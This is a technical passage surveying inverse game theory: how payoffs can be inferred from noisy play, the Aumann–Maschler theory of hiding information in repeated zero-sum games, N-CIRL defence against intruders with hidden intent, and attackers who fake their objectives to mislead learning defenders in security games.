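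$$(Ay)_i - (Ay)_1 = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{x_i}{x_1}, \qquad (x^\top A)_j - (x^\top A)_1 = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{y_j}{y_1}$$

These equations are linear in the unknown payoffs. If the row player has $m$ actions and the column player has $n$, there are $m - 1$ equations of the first form and $n - 1$ of the second, so $m + n - 2$ equations for $mn$ unknown payoffs. If each player has ten actions, there are 18 equations for 100 unknowns.

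That is far too few. Whatever the players' odds are, as long as they use every action, the table

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\log x_i - \log y_j}{\beta}$$

fits them perfectly. In this game, neither player's ranking of its own actions depends on what the other does, so neither has any reason to think about its opponent. Noise alone doesn't let an observer distinguish a real contest from two people each following their own tastes.

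In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make up the shortfall by assuming that the observer knows which features of an outcome matter, but not how much. Each payoff is then $A_{ij} = \phi(i,j)^\top \theta$, where $\phi(i,j)$ is a known list of $d$ numbers describing the outcome and $\theta$ is an unknown list of $d$ weights. The equations become

$$\sum_j y_j\,[\phi(i,j) - \phi(1,j)]^\top \theta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{x_i}{x_1}, \qquad \sum_i x_i\,[\phi(i,j) - \phi(i,1)]^\top \theta = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{y_j}{y_1}$$

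Let $X$ be the matrix of coefficients on the left, with $m + n - 2$ rows and $d$ columns. Liao and colleagues prove that the play identifies $\theta$ uniquely if and only if $X$ has rank $d$, which means that $d$ of the equations are independent. This requires at least as many equations as features, but having that many is not enough, because some equations may follow from the others.

### Two small tests

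Matching pennies fails the rank condition. Suppose the observer knows that row receives $\theta$ if the coins match and $-\theta$ if they differ, and has to find only $\theta$. A negative $\theta$ means that row wants the coins to differ. Noisy players still show heads half the time, so row's coefficient is $\tfrac12(-1-1) + \tfrac12(1+1) = 0$. Column's is also 0, and the logarithms on the right are both $\log 1 = 0$, so both equations reduce to $0 \cdot \theta = 0$. The rank of $X$ is 0, which is less than the number of features, 1, so the observer cannot tell which player wants the coins to match.

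The small game passes. Suppose the observer knows that its payoffs are $\theta$ times the usual table and that $\beta = 1$. With $x$ for the probability of top and $y$ for the probability of left, the equations are

$$\log\frac{x}{1-x} = (5y - 2)\,\theta, \qquad \log\frac{y}{1-y} = (2 - 5x)\,\theta$$

If the true $\theta$ is 1, solving these numerically gives $x \approx 0.489$ and $y \approx 0.391$, whereas at the Nash equilibrium both are 0.4. An observer who sees this play and puts it back into the equations gets

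$$-0.045 = -0.045\,\theta, \qquad -0.443 = -0.443\,\theta$$

and either one gives $\theta = 1$. If $\theta$ had been −1, the two players would have exchanged odds, with row playing top 39.1% of the time and column playing left 48.9%. Noisy play therefore shows who wants the top-left cell, which Nash play could not.

This works well with perfect data, but the equation for row is very sensitive to sampling error. Its coefficient, $5y - 2$, is zero when column plays left with probability 2/5, which would make row indifferent, and 0.391 is close to that. Suppose that in 1,000 rounds row plays top 48.9% of the time, as expected, but column plays left 41% of the time, which is an ordinary sampling error. The row equation becomes $-0.044 = 0.05\,\theta$, so $\theta = -0.88$, which has the wrong sign. The column equation becomes $-0.364 = -0.445\,\theta$, so $\theta = 0.82$. Liao and colleagues combine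 the equations by least squares, which gives little weight to equations with small coefficients, and get 0.80 here. On its own, the row equation would need about 90 times as many rounds as the column equation to be equally accurate.

Better players' payoffs are harder to infer from their choices. With a tenth of the noise ($\beta = 10$), the players choose their first actions 40.9% and 39.3% of the time. Both coefficients are below 0.05 in magnitude, and 1,000 rounds are too few to tell reliably which player wants the top-left cell. With ten times the noise ($\beta = 0.1$), the rates are 51.1% and 48.6%, which 1,000 rounds can barely distinguish from 50%. The observer learns most from players whose noise is between these extremes.

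### Error bounds and experiments

For games that satisfy the rank condition, Liao and colleagues bound the error of an observer who estimates the players' odds by counting moves. After $N$ rounds, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the sum of squared errors over the whole payoff table is at most a constant times

$$\frac{m^2 + n^2 + (m+n)\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

Typical errors therefore halve when the observer has four times as much data. The argument requires the errors in the estimated odds to be smaller than the probability of each player's rarest action, so rarely played actions make the problem harder. If the rank condition fails, the method returns a set of weights that, with high probability, contains every $\theta$ consistent with the play. This set shrinks towards the true set at the same rate, but more data will not reduce it to a single $\theta$.

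An expanded version of the paper by Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tests the method on simulated players over 1,000 to a million rounds. In a game with two features, where one player had four actions and the other had six, the errors in both the weights and the payoffs fell at close to the predicted rate. In another game, with six features and six actions for each player, the ten available equations did not determine the six unknown weights, and the estimates did not converge to the true values. The play predicted from the wrong payoffs still converged to the true play. An estimate can therefore predict behaviour in the observed game very well and still be wrong about what the players want, which matters if the observer plans to use it in a different game.

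The same approach works for Markov games. In each state the players behave as if playing a one-round game whose payoffs include the value of later play. The observer solves the equations for these long-run payoffs, estimates how actions change the state, and subtracts the expected future value to obtain the immediate reward. The observer works backwards from the last step, so they can identify the reward at a given step only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one. The simplest version also requires the players to visit every state reasonably often. Another version fits a single model of behaviour across states and controls only the average error, weighted by how often the players visit each state.

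In a simulated Markov game with four states and six steps, Liao and colleagues increased the number of samples from 10,000 to 100,000. The error in predicted play fell by two-thirds, from 0.0071 to 0.0024, which is about what the theory predicts. The error in the rewards fell only from 2.46 to 1.44. The last doubling of the data reduced it by 8%, whereas an error inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size would have fallen by 29%. Liao and colleagues describe the method as sample-efficient, though they acknowledge that the reward errors can be relatively large. These results support that description better for the predictions of play than for the rewards.

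### When the noise is unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows $\beta$, which is rarely realistic. *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, by Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), drops this assumption. It describes noise by the temperature $\tau = 1/\beta$. Play depends only on the ratio of payoffs to temperature, so the observer cannot distinguish careful players with little at stake from careless players with a lot at stake. In the small game, the observed odds imply that $\theta/\tau = 1$, which fits $\theta = 1$ with $\tau = 1$ as well as $\theta = 10$ with $\tau = 10$.

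Virk and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the size of the weights, $\|\theta\|$, is known. Their method estimates $\theta/\tau$ by least squares and rescales the estimate to that size, which also gives the temperature. They prove that this identifies both the weights and the temperature if and only if the rank condition holds and the players do not choose all their actions equally often. The errors again shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

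They compared the blind method with the older method of Liao and colleagues on simulated games with ten actions per player, weights of total size 1 and a true temperature of 2. After 10,000 rounds, the average error in the weights was 0.12 for the blind method and 0.14 for the older method with the correct temperature. The older method's error rose to 0.50 when it assumed a temperature of 1 and to 1.04 when it assumed 4. These larger errors arise mostly because assuming half the true temperature halves every estimated weight, and assuming double doubles them. The blind method avoids this because it is given the correct total size of the weights, and the older method is not.

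It therefore replaces one piece of outside knowledge with another. Virk and colleagues show that an error in the assumed size changes the estimated temperature by the same factor. The relative weights of the features remain accurate, though, even when the assumed size is ten times too large or too small. These weights are what an observer wants for many purposes, and the ratio $\theta/\tau$ is enough to predict how the same players would behave in a new game if they are equally noisy there.

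### What the methods take for granted

All these results depend on the observer knowing the right features. The observer of the small game recovered $\theta = 1$ only because it knew that the payoffs were some multiple of the table. Players who simply preferred bottom slightly and right more strongly could have produced the same odds. The observer would still have concluded that $\theta = 1$, and it could not have detected the error from the fit, which would have been perfect.

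The players must also keep playing the same game in the same way. Suppose the two players of the small game exchange roles halfway through the record, so that $\theta$ is 1 in the first half and −1 in the second. Over the whole record, each chooses their first action about 44% of the time. The row equation then gives $\theta = -1.2$, the column equation gives 1.2, and least squares gives 0, which would mean that nothing was at stake. The observer can tell from this contradiction that something is wrong, but such a contradiction can appear only when there are more equations than unknowns.

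The simulations give little evidence of how often real players meet these conditions, because both Liao and colleagues and Virk and colleagues generated their data from players who follow the QRE equations exactly, with the same level of noise on both sides. Liao and colleagues propose using their method to audit the pricing algorithms of competing firms, and they cite evidence that such algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit coordination. But firms that keep prices high together have a common interest, so the zero-sum equations do not describe them. Another proposed use is in cybersecurity, where attackers change their methods and do not want defenders to understand them.

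None of the methods accounts for players who care about being observed. In the soccer experiment, B played against A as if C were not watching. B won 77% of decided games against an opponent who moved at random, but only about half against C once C had good estimates of the rewards. If B had expected to face C later, it would therefore have had a reason to play differently while C was learning.

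## Opponents who hide their objective

A player who knows that an opponent is watching must weigh what each move earns now against what it reveals. The two-state game from the first section shows this if we make its payoffs opposed. As before, a fair coin flip determines the state, and only the row player sees the result. Row still earns 1 for top-left in state 1 and for bottom-right in state 2, and 0 otherwise, but column now loses whatever row earns.

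### Using a secret and keeping it

When the two players shared their payoffs, row did best to play truthfully, choosing top in state 1 and bottom in state 2. Suppose row still does this. In the first round column can only guess, so row earns 1/2 on average. Row's move reveals the state, so from the second round on column plays right in state 1 and left in state 2, avoiding the only cell where it loses anything. Row earns nothing after the first round, so its average total is 1/2.

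Row could instead toss a coin in every round and play top or bottom with equal probability, whatever the state. This is a non-revealing strategy: row plays the same way in both states, so column's belief stays at 1/2 however long it watches. If column plays left with probability $q$, row's expected payoff in each round is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12\, q + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12\,(1-q) = \tfrac14$$

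With a discount factor of 0.9, Row's total payoff is 2.5, five times what it would earn by playing truthfully. Row gives up half of its first-round payoff to protect its payoffs in all later rounds.

The exact optimum is somewhat higher, because a very slight hint barely lowers row's later payoffs. Suppose row plays truthfully with probability 53% in the first round and then hides its information in every later round. The first round is worth 0.265 instead of 0.25. Column's belief in state 1 moves only to 0.53 or 0.47, which lowers row's payoff in each later round from 0.25 to $0.53 \times 0.47 = 0.2491$. The total is 2.507. Row does better still by slightly favouring the truthful action in every round, and the best possible total is about 2.56.

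Secrecy is not always best when interests are opposed. If we negate the payoffs, row loses 1 at those two cells and column gains 1. Row can avoid any loss by playing bottom in state 1 and top in state 2. Its first move tells column the state, but column can't use this information because it gains only if row plays the wrong action. If row instead hid the state by tossing a coin each round, it would lose 1/4 a round on average, or 2.5 in total, so it should reveal the state immediately.

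### The Aumann–Maschler theorem

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found the general rule for when to hide. Their theory began in the early 1960s with reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, as *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) recounts. The original concern was uncertainty about the other side's arsenal, but the reports, published as the book *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Aumann, 1995), cover concealment in any repeated contest.

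In their model, chance picks a state $k$ with probability $p_k$ and only row learns it. The players then repeat the zero-sum game with payoff table $G^k$ and see each other's moves. If row never uses its information, the game is equivalent to the average game, whose table is $\sum_k p_k G^k$. Let $u(p)$ be the value of this average game. In the two-state game, let $p$ be the probability of state 1. The average table then has $p$ at top-left, $1-p$ at bottom-right and zeros elsewhere, so its value is $u(p) = p(1-p)$.

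If we plot $u(p)$ against column's belief $p$, from 0 to 1, and pull a string tight over the curve from one end to the other, the string lies on the curve's upward bulges and runs straight across its dips. The string traces the concave envelope of $u$, written $\text{cav}\,u$, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. By the theorem, the informed player can secure a long-run average payoff of $\text{cav}\,u(p)$ per round and no more.

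In the two-state game, the curve is a single hump, so the string stretched over it lies on the curve everywhere, and row should reveal nothing. With negated payoffs, the curve is a bowl, $-p(1-p)$, which touches zero at both ends. The string then runs straight across at height zero, and row achieves that value by revealing the state, which moves column's belief to one end or the other.

Between these extremes, row sometimes does best to reveal part of what it knows. In a handbook chapter, also called *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, Renault (2018) presents Aumann and Maschler's example, in which the two states are again equally likely and row's payoffs are:

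| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If row reveals the state, column plays middle in state 1 and left in state 2, and row gets 0. If row reveals nothing, column plays right. Each of row's actions is then worth 2 in one state and −2 in the other, so row again averages 0. The graph of $u$ is shaped like an M, with peaks of height 1 at beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4 and a valley of height 0 at 1/2. The string runs flat from peak to peak, so at a belief of 1/2 row can secure 1.

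To do so, row has to move column's belief to one of the peaks. In state 1, row picks top with probability 3/4 and bottom with probability 1/4. In state 2, it reverses these probabilities. It then repeats the chosen action forever. If column sees top, Bayes' rule raises its belief in state 1 from 1/2 to 3/4. At that belief, column loses 3 on average by playing left and 1 by playing middle or right, so its expected loss is at least 1. If column sees bottom, its belief in state 1 falls to 1/4 and, by symmetry, its expected loss is again at least 1.

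The same method works for any game. If row wants column's belief to become $q_s$ with probability $\lambda_s$, and these beliefs average to the prior $p$, row should send signal $s$ in state $k$ with probability $\lambda_s\, q_s(k)/p_k$. Here the signal is row's action, so row should play top in state 1 with probability $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 / \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$.

A hint that helps row in one game can hurt it in another. Suppose row plays this game and the two-state game side by side against the same opponent, with one coin flip setting the state in both. Played separately, the first would be worth 1 to row and the second 1/4. But the hint that earns row 1 in the first game leaves column with a belief of 1/4 or 3/4 in the second, where row's payoff falls to 3/16. Row's best total is therefore $1\tfrac{3}{16}$, which is 1/16 less than under separate play, because the same opponent observes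 both games. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) studies such leaks in general.

### Why the informed player cannot do better

If column knows row's strategy, row cannot use its information without changing column's belief. Renault proves that the expected change in column's belief in a round equals the expected distance between the probabilities row gives its actions in the true state and the probabilities column would expect by averaging over the states. If row uses the same probabilities in every state, both the change and the distance are zero.

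Column's belief always lies between 0 and 1, and its expected value after the next round equals its current value, since otherwise column would revise it now. This limits the expected total of its squared movements, however long the game lasts. So in a long game the belief must nearly stop moving at some point, and from then on row plays almost the same way in every state. Column can then hold row to about $u$ at the belief it has reached, and the average of $u$ over the beliefs it might reach cannot exceed the envelope.

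This argument also shows how much a shorter game is worth to row. If $v_T(p)$ is the value per round over $T$ rounds, and $M$ is the largest payoff in absolute size, then

$$\text{cav}\,u(p) \;\le\; v_T(p) \;\le\; \text{cav}\,u(p) + \frac{M \sum_k \sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

In the two-state game the upper limit over $T$ rounds is $1/4 + 1/\sqrt{T}$. Row earns 1/2 in a single round, at most 0.35 a round over 100 rounds, and at most 0.26 over 10,000. Renault also shows that the value per round never rises as the game gets longer. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends the theorem beyond average payoffs, showing that the envelope is still the most the informed player can guarantee when no finite number of rounds affects the payoff.

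The state has been fixed so far, but a secret loses value more slowly when the state changes. *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information* (2014) examines the two-state game when the state persists from one round to the next with a probability between 1/2 and 1. At 1/2, column learns nothing about the next state from row's current move, so row can play truthfully every time and earn 1/2 a round, twice what it can secure in the long run with a fixed state. For probabilities strictly between 1/2 and 1, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues point out that column's belief drifts back towards the long-run frequencies of the states even if row reveals nothing. Row may reveal some information in one round and hide it in another, depending on column's current belief.

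If both players have private information, the long game may have no single value. Renault gives an example by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir in which each player has one of two types. The first player can guarantee an average payoff of −1/4 but no more, while the second player can guarantee only that the first gets no more than 0.

### Defence without a belief

In the proof above, column replies to its current belief, which it can compute only if it knows row's strategy. Suppose column sees row play top in the two-state game but doesn't know row's strategy. If row is playing truthfully, the state is certainly 1, but if row is tossing a coin, the move gives no information about the state.

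It would be risky for column to assume that row is playing the best strategy. If column believes that row is tossing a coin, column has no reason to react to row's moves and might as well toss a coin too. A row player who notices this can play truthfully forever and earn 1/2 per round, for a discounted total of 5 instead of 2.56.

Column's solution, which comes from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, is to keep a tally for each possible state. It counts how often the players have landed on top-left, which is what row has earned if the state is 1, and how often on bottom-right, which is what row has earned if the state is 2. Its aim is to keep both frequencies at or below 1/4. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the amounts by which they exceed 1/4, counting a shortfall as zero. Whenever either is positive, column plays left with probability

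$$\frac{e_2}{e_1 + e_2}$$

Suppose that after 100 rounds the players have landed on top-left 30 times and on bottom-right 27 times. These frequencies exceed 1/4 by 0.05 and 0.02, so column plays left with probability only 2/7, because it has given up more in top-left. Over time this holds row's average payoff to 1/4 in whichever state is true, and Renault gives a bound on the remaining excess that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Column needs to know which objectives row might have, but it never estimates which one row does have. An observer that only wants to limit its losses therefore does not need to infer the opponent's objective, at least in a long game with a fixed state.

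### Non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues turned this theory into a counterpart of the assistance game, which they call non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (N-CIRL). They had network security in mind, where a defender doesn't know whether an intruder is looking for payment details or trying to reach the computer that controls a plant's machinery.

The attacker knows its fixed objective $\theta$, which Zhang and colleagues call its intent. The defender knows only the prior probability of each possible intent. In every round, both players choose actions $a$ and $d$ simultaneously, the network moves from state $s$ to $s'$, and both see the actions and the new state. The attacker receives $R(s,a,d,s';\theta)$ and the defender receives the negative of this. Neither sees any rewards during play, since a defender who could see its own losses might infer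 $\theta$ from them.

In many games with private information on both sides, each player must form beliefs about the other's beliefs, then about the other's beliefs about those, and so on. N-CIRL avoids this because the attacker knows everything the defender knows. To plan, the attacker only needs to track the state $s$ and the belief $b$ about its intent that a defender who knew its strategy would hold. After action $a$, Bayes' rule updates this belief to $b'$ using the probability $\pi^A(a \mid s,\theta)$ that an attacker with intent $\theta$ takes that action. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the observer takes these probabilities from a fixed model of how people pursue goals, but here the attacker chooses them. If it makes an action equally likely under every intent, observing that action leaves the belief unchanged, so $b' = b$.

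The value of the game to the attacker then satisfies a recursion:

$$v(s,b) = \max_{\pi^A} \min_{\pi^D} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, R(s,a,d,s';\theta) + \gamma\, v(s', b') \,\big]$$

The first term is what the attacker earns now, and the second is what the rest of the game is worth after the defender has learned from the move. In the two-state game, if row plays truthfully with probability $x$ in both states, the recursion for the first round reduces to

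$$v(\tfrac12) = \max_x \big[\, \tfrac{x}{2} + 0.9\, v(x) \,\big]$$

where $v(x)$ is the value once column gives one of the states probability $x$. Choosing $x = 1$ earns 1/2 now and leaves $v(1) = 0$. Choosing $x = 1/2$ in every round gives 2.5.

Solving this recursion gives the attacker's strategy but not the defender's. The defender would need $b'$ to continue, and computing $b'$ requires $\pi^A$, which it does not know. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a second, artificial game, the dual game, in which the attacker picks its own intent at the start and receives a bonus $\zeta(\theta)$ for picking $\theta$. The bonus can be negative, in which case it works like an entry fee. The defender tracks this list of bonuses instead of a belief. The value of the dual game is

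$$w(s,\zeta) = \min_{\pi^D,\, \xi} \; \max_{\theta,\, a} \; \Big\{ \zeta(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[ R(s,a,d,s';\theta) + \gamma \big( w(s', \xi_{a,s'}) - \xi_{a,s'}(\theta) \big) \big] \Big\}$$

The defender chooses its probabilities $\pi^D$ for this round, together with a new list of bonuses $\xi_{a,s'}$ for each possible action and next state. The recursion subtracts $\xi_{a,s'}(\theta)$ because $w(s', \xi_{a,s'})$ already includes it. These calculations don't use the attacker's strategy. For a suitable starting list, the defender's equilibrium strategy in the dual game is also its equilibrium strategy in the real game.

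In the two-state game, suppose row must pay a fee of 2.57, just above the value of the game, whichever state it picks, and column wants to stop row from coming out ahead. Column plays left or right with equal probability in the first round and sees row play top. If the state is 1, row has earned 0.5 on average, so the remaining fee, in the next round's terms, is $(2.57 - 0.5)/0.9 = 2.3$. If the state is 2, row has earned nothing, and the remaining fee is $2.57/0.9$, about 2.86. Column must now hold row to less in state 1 than in state 2, so it becomes more likely to play right. The list of remaining fees works like the tally in Blackwell's method, with discounting added.

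Beliefs and bonuses can take infinitely many values, so no computer can solve either recursion at every point. Zhang and colleagues adapt point-based value iteration, a standard approximation method for one-agent problems with hidden information. They start with a small set of points, compute the value at each by linear programming, and repeat until the values settle. Then they add new points that play could reach. For the attacker, these are the beliefs farthest from those already in the set. The algorithm interpolates between points, which gives a lower bound on $v$ because $v$ is concave in the belief, and an upper bound on $w$ because $w$ is convex in the bonuses. The original method would have required the attacker to know the defender's strategy, but working point by point removes this requirement.

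### The intrusion experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on attack graphs, diagrams of how an intruder can move through a network. Each node is a condition, such as control of a certain machine, and each edge is an exploit leading from one condition to another. In every round the attacker attempts exploits whose starting conditions it has already met, and the defender chooses which exploits to block. An unblocked exploit succeeds with probability 0.8. How much the attacker gains from new conditions depends on its private intent, and each side incurs a penalty for its actions.

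The games used random graphs with 6 to 10 nodes, 20 graphs of each size, and had 8 to 64 states and 54 to 676 actions for each player. The attacker had one of 10 possible intents, and a game lasted as many rounds as the graph had nodes. The attacker earned less on average against the N-CIRL defender than against a defender that had inferred an intent from records of past equilibrium play and played the equilibrium strategy for that intent.

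But the second defender's inferred intent was generally not the attacker's current one. The experiment therefore compares a defender who adapts with one who is confidently wrong, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from learning. A third defender who hedged across all ten intents and never updated would have been a useful comparison.

A smaller example from the same paper separates the two effects. A thief can steal from a museum or a gallery in each of two rounds while a guard watches one of them. A theft from the museum is worth $\theta$ to the thief and a theft from the gallery is worth $1-\theta$, but the thief gets half as much on average if the guard is in the same place. The thief had $\theta = 1/3$ when the guard's records were made, but now has $\theta = 2/3$. A guard who relies on the records waits at the gallery, and the thief robs the museum twice for a total of $4/3$.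 An adaptive guard tosses a coin in the first round, sees the thief go to the museum, and guards the museum in the second. The thief's expected total is then $1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6$.

A guard who learned nothing and tossed a coin in both rounds would limit this thief to 1. So two-thirds of the improvement comes from dropping the outdated estimate and one-third from learning.

Even that third is too high, because the thief has a better reply. If it goes to the gallery first, it earns only 1/4 on average, but the guard then expects it there again, and it takes 2/3 from the unguarded museum. Its total is 11/12, more than 5/6, so the strategies in the example are not an equilibrium. If $\theta$ is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3, the thief does best to choose its first target at random, and the value of the game is 7/8. The guard learns nothing from the first round of that equilibrium, but it still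 does 1/8 better than a guard who never reacts, because the thief gives up that much to hide its objective. Similarly, in the two-state game, row would earn 1/2 a round against a column player who never reacted, but earns only 1/4 a round in the long run against one who does.

### Must an attacker reveal its aim?

Zhang and colleagues believe their defender does well because an attacker "can only deceive for so long" before it has to pursue its true objective, which reveals its intent. They support this explanation with an earlier result that an informed player cannot exploit private information without revealing some of it.

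The suggestion fails in the two-state game, where row can toss a coin every round and earn 1/4 a round while column learns nothing, however long it watches. The earlier result still holds, but it is narrower than the suggestion. Row would also earn 1/4 if it did not know the state, so it gains nothing from its information. An attacker has to reveal its aim only if the actions that serve that aim differ from those that would serve another, and it cannot earn enough from actions that serve both.

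A deadline changes this. In a two-state game of ten rounds without discounting, row can hide for nine rounds and play truthfully in the last, when column has no time left to use what it learns. Row then earns $9/4 + 1/2 = 2.75$, compared with 2.5 for hiding throughout. The intrusion experiment also had a fixed number of rounds, and its attacker gains from each condition only the first time it meets that condition, so it can't keep collecting from a neutral action. The suggestion is therefore more plausible for attack graphs than for contests that go on indefinitely.

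Recent work on pursuit games shows a player hiding its objective until a particular moment, then revealing it. In G. Hexner's 1979 game, one player tries to finish close to a target that only it knows, while keeping an opponent away from that target. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) uses a version with two possible targets. The informed player moves the same way whichever target is the true one until about halfway through, then heads openly for the true one. Turning later would leave the opponent less time to respond, but it would require a sharper turn, which takes more effort. The player has to reveal its target to reach it, so it does this when the disadvantage is smallest.

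In an earlier paper, *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, the same three researchers (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2025) explain that such games are hard to solve because players can move in any direction at any speed. Methods that list all the actions, as poker programs do, quickly need too much computation. The researchers instead use the fact that with $I$ possible objectives, the informed player never needs to randomise among more than $I$ actions at any point, and the uninformed player never needs more than $I + 1$. Like Zhang and colleagues, they solve for the two players separately, using a dual game for the uninformed one. They also note that the informed player may have to manipulate beliefs at several moments when positions and speeds matter, whereas in the repeated games of Aumann and Maschler this happens only in the first round.

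The 2026 method solves Hexner's game in under a minute, down from five minutes. It can also recompute the plan during play, taking about 72 milliseconds a step. In a simulated drone landing, where random disturbances affected an attacker's speed, recomputing improved the drone's score by an average of 0.105 over 1,600 runs. The effect is statistically clear but small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.37. The speed-up applies only to the player with the secret. Ghimire and colleagues leave the uninformed player to future work because the same shortcuts help less with that player's dual game.

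An opponent may also want to hide something other than its objective. In *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025), an attacker crosses a grid towards a goal that everyone knows, but it plans with a private map that is coarse in some regions. Within a coarse region, it must choose its moves with the same probabilities at every position. The defender watches the first part of the route and then places a barrier. If the map is coarse near the goal, one of the barriers forces the attacker to wander at random, while another leaves it a straight path. In simulations, the attacker randomised its early route to make the defender choose badly, and did significantly better than when it followed an optimal route that revealed its map. Guan and colleagues stress that the attacker conceals its map only when this improves its own result,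 whereas some earlier methods maximise the observer's uncertainty. In the negated two-state game, for example, a policy of maximum uncertainty would lower row's payoff by 1/4 a round for no benefit.

Guan and colleagues assume that the attacker commits to a strategy the defender knows, so the defender can use Bayes' rule directly. Real defenders rarely know the attacker's strategy, and much recent work on attackers instead assumes a fixed model of goal-seeking behaviour. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies single-agent Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to records of attacks. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) update their estimate of an adversary's goals with each new observation, so that a defender can respond in real time.

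A fast estimate from a fixed model is useful against attackers who do not know or care that someone is modelling them, but an attacker who does can exploit the model. Suppose an observer of the two-state game assumes that row plays the truthful action 80% of the time. If row chooses its actions by coin toss and the observer sees 50 tops and 50 bottoms, both states fit equally well and the estimate stays at 1/2, as it would for any observer. But a row player who knows about the 80% assumption can also mislead the observer. By playing the wrong action for a few rounds, giving up some payoff, it can make the observer confident of the wrong state.

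## Opponents who fake an objective

A player can earn more by faking an objective than by hiding it, because faking moves the observer to a false belief, while hiding leaves the observer's initial belief unchanged. Suppose column, the observer in the two-state game, assumes that row plays the truthful action 80% of the time. The state is 1, and row alternates between bottom and top. After row plays bottom, column thinks state 2 is four times as likely as state 1, so it plays left, which is safe in state 2. Row then plays top and earns 1. Seeing top returns column's belief to 1/2, so row can repeat the cycle. Row averages 1/2 a round, compared with 1/4 from hiding.

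This works only because column is wrong about row's strategy. If column knew that row always opens with the wrong action, the first move would reveal the state just as a truthful move would. A fake lasts longer if it copies the behaviour of someone who really has another objective, because an observer cannot then tell the two apart from their moves alone.

### One guard and two targets

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and responds. When security planners use these games, the defender leads by choosing how likely each target is to be guarded. The attacker can learn these probabilities through surveillance, but not where the guards will be on a given day. Los Angeles Airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service have used scheduling systems based on such games. The best schedule depends on what the attacker wants. A defender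 who doesn't know this can use a learning algorithm that tries different schedules and records where the attacker strikes.

Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, show how an attacker can exploit such an algorithm. In their example, the defender has one guard and two targets, A and B. She loses 1 if an attack succeeds on either target and nothing if it fails. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing from a failure. If she guards A with probability $c$ and B with probability $1-c$, he expects

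$$3(1-c) \ \text{ from attacking A,} \qquad c \ \text{ from attacking B.}$$

The two are equal at $c = 3/4$. If she guarded A less, he would attack A with a better chance of success. If she guarded A more, he would switch to B, which she would then guard less than a quarter of the time. Her best schedule is therefore (3/4, 1/4). By convention, the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, because she could make him prefer A by guarding it slightly less. He attacks A, and the expected payoffs are 3/4 for him and −1/4 for her.

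Now suppose he behaves as though both targets were worth 1. When she tries guarding A 60% of the time, he attacks B, although an honest attacker would expect $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$ from A and only 0.6 from B. The algorithm infers from responses like this that he values the targets equally, and she settles on (1/2, 1/2). He then attacks A, as someone indifferent between the targets might, and expects 3/2, twice his honest payoff. Her expected payoff falls to −1/2.

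The intruder in the two-server example could do the same. He gains 1 from records and 3 from payments, while the company loses 3 and 1. If the company learned his true gains, it would guard payments about 75% of the time, and he would gain about 0.75. If he instead behaved as though his gains matched the company's losses, it would guard records 75% of the time, and he would gain $0.75 \times 3 = 2.25$ by attacking payments. The company's expected loss would rise from about 0.25 to 0.75.

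### A lie that makes learning useless

In both examples the defender ends up playing her maximin strategy, which has the best guaranteed payoff. Gan and colleagues prove that in every security game of this kind, the attacker has an optimal lie that makes her play this strategy. She could have computed it without knowing anything about him, so she gains nothing from learning.

The proof relies on the fact that guarding a target more always helps her and hurts him if he attacks it. Suppose some lie earned him more than he could get against her maximin schedule. Then the lie must have led her to give the target he attacks less protection than that schedule does, so her expected payoff there would be below her maximin payoff. But she would never choose such a schedule, whatever she believed about him, because the maximin schedule guarantees her more.

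If the defender's maximin strategy guards every target some of the time and none all of the time, then every optimal lie by the attacker leads her to play that strategy. One such lie is that the game is zero-sum. She may well believe it, since attackers often want to cause the harm that defenders want to prevent. The lie is also easy to keep up, because a zero-sum attacker would be indifferent between all the targets under this strategy. The lying attacker can therefore attack the target he prefers without giving himself away.

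The theorem assumes that the attacker keeps lying indefinitely, and it ignores what both sides gain or lose while she is learning. In the guard example, the attacker loses little during this period. He loses at most 1 for each misleading answer, and once she has settled on a schedule he gains an extra 3/4 in every round, so he would make up for ten misleading answers within 14 rounds. An attacker who planned only a few attacks would do better to attack his preferred target from the start.

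### Rules that allow for lying

The defender's mistake is to trust whatever she learns. She can instead commit in advance to a policy that assigns a schedule to each type of attacker she might appear to face, where a type is a full set of payoffs. The attacker knows this policy when he chooses how to behave. Suppose she lowers B's coverage to 0.49 whenever he seems to value the targets equally. An attacker who really did value them equally would now strictly prefer B, so an impostor has to attack B to keep up the pretense. This earns him 0.51, less than the 3/4 he would get by behaving honestly.

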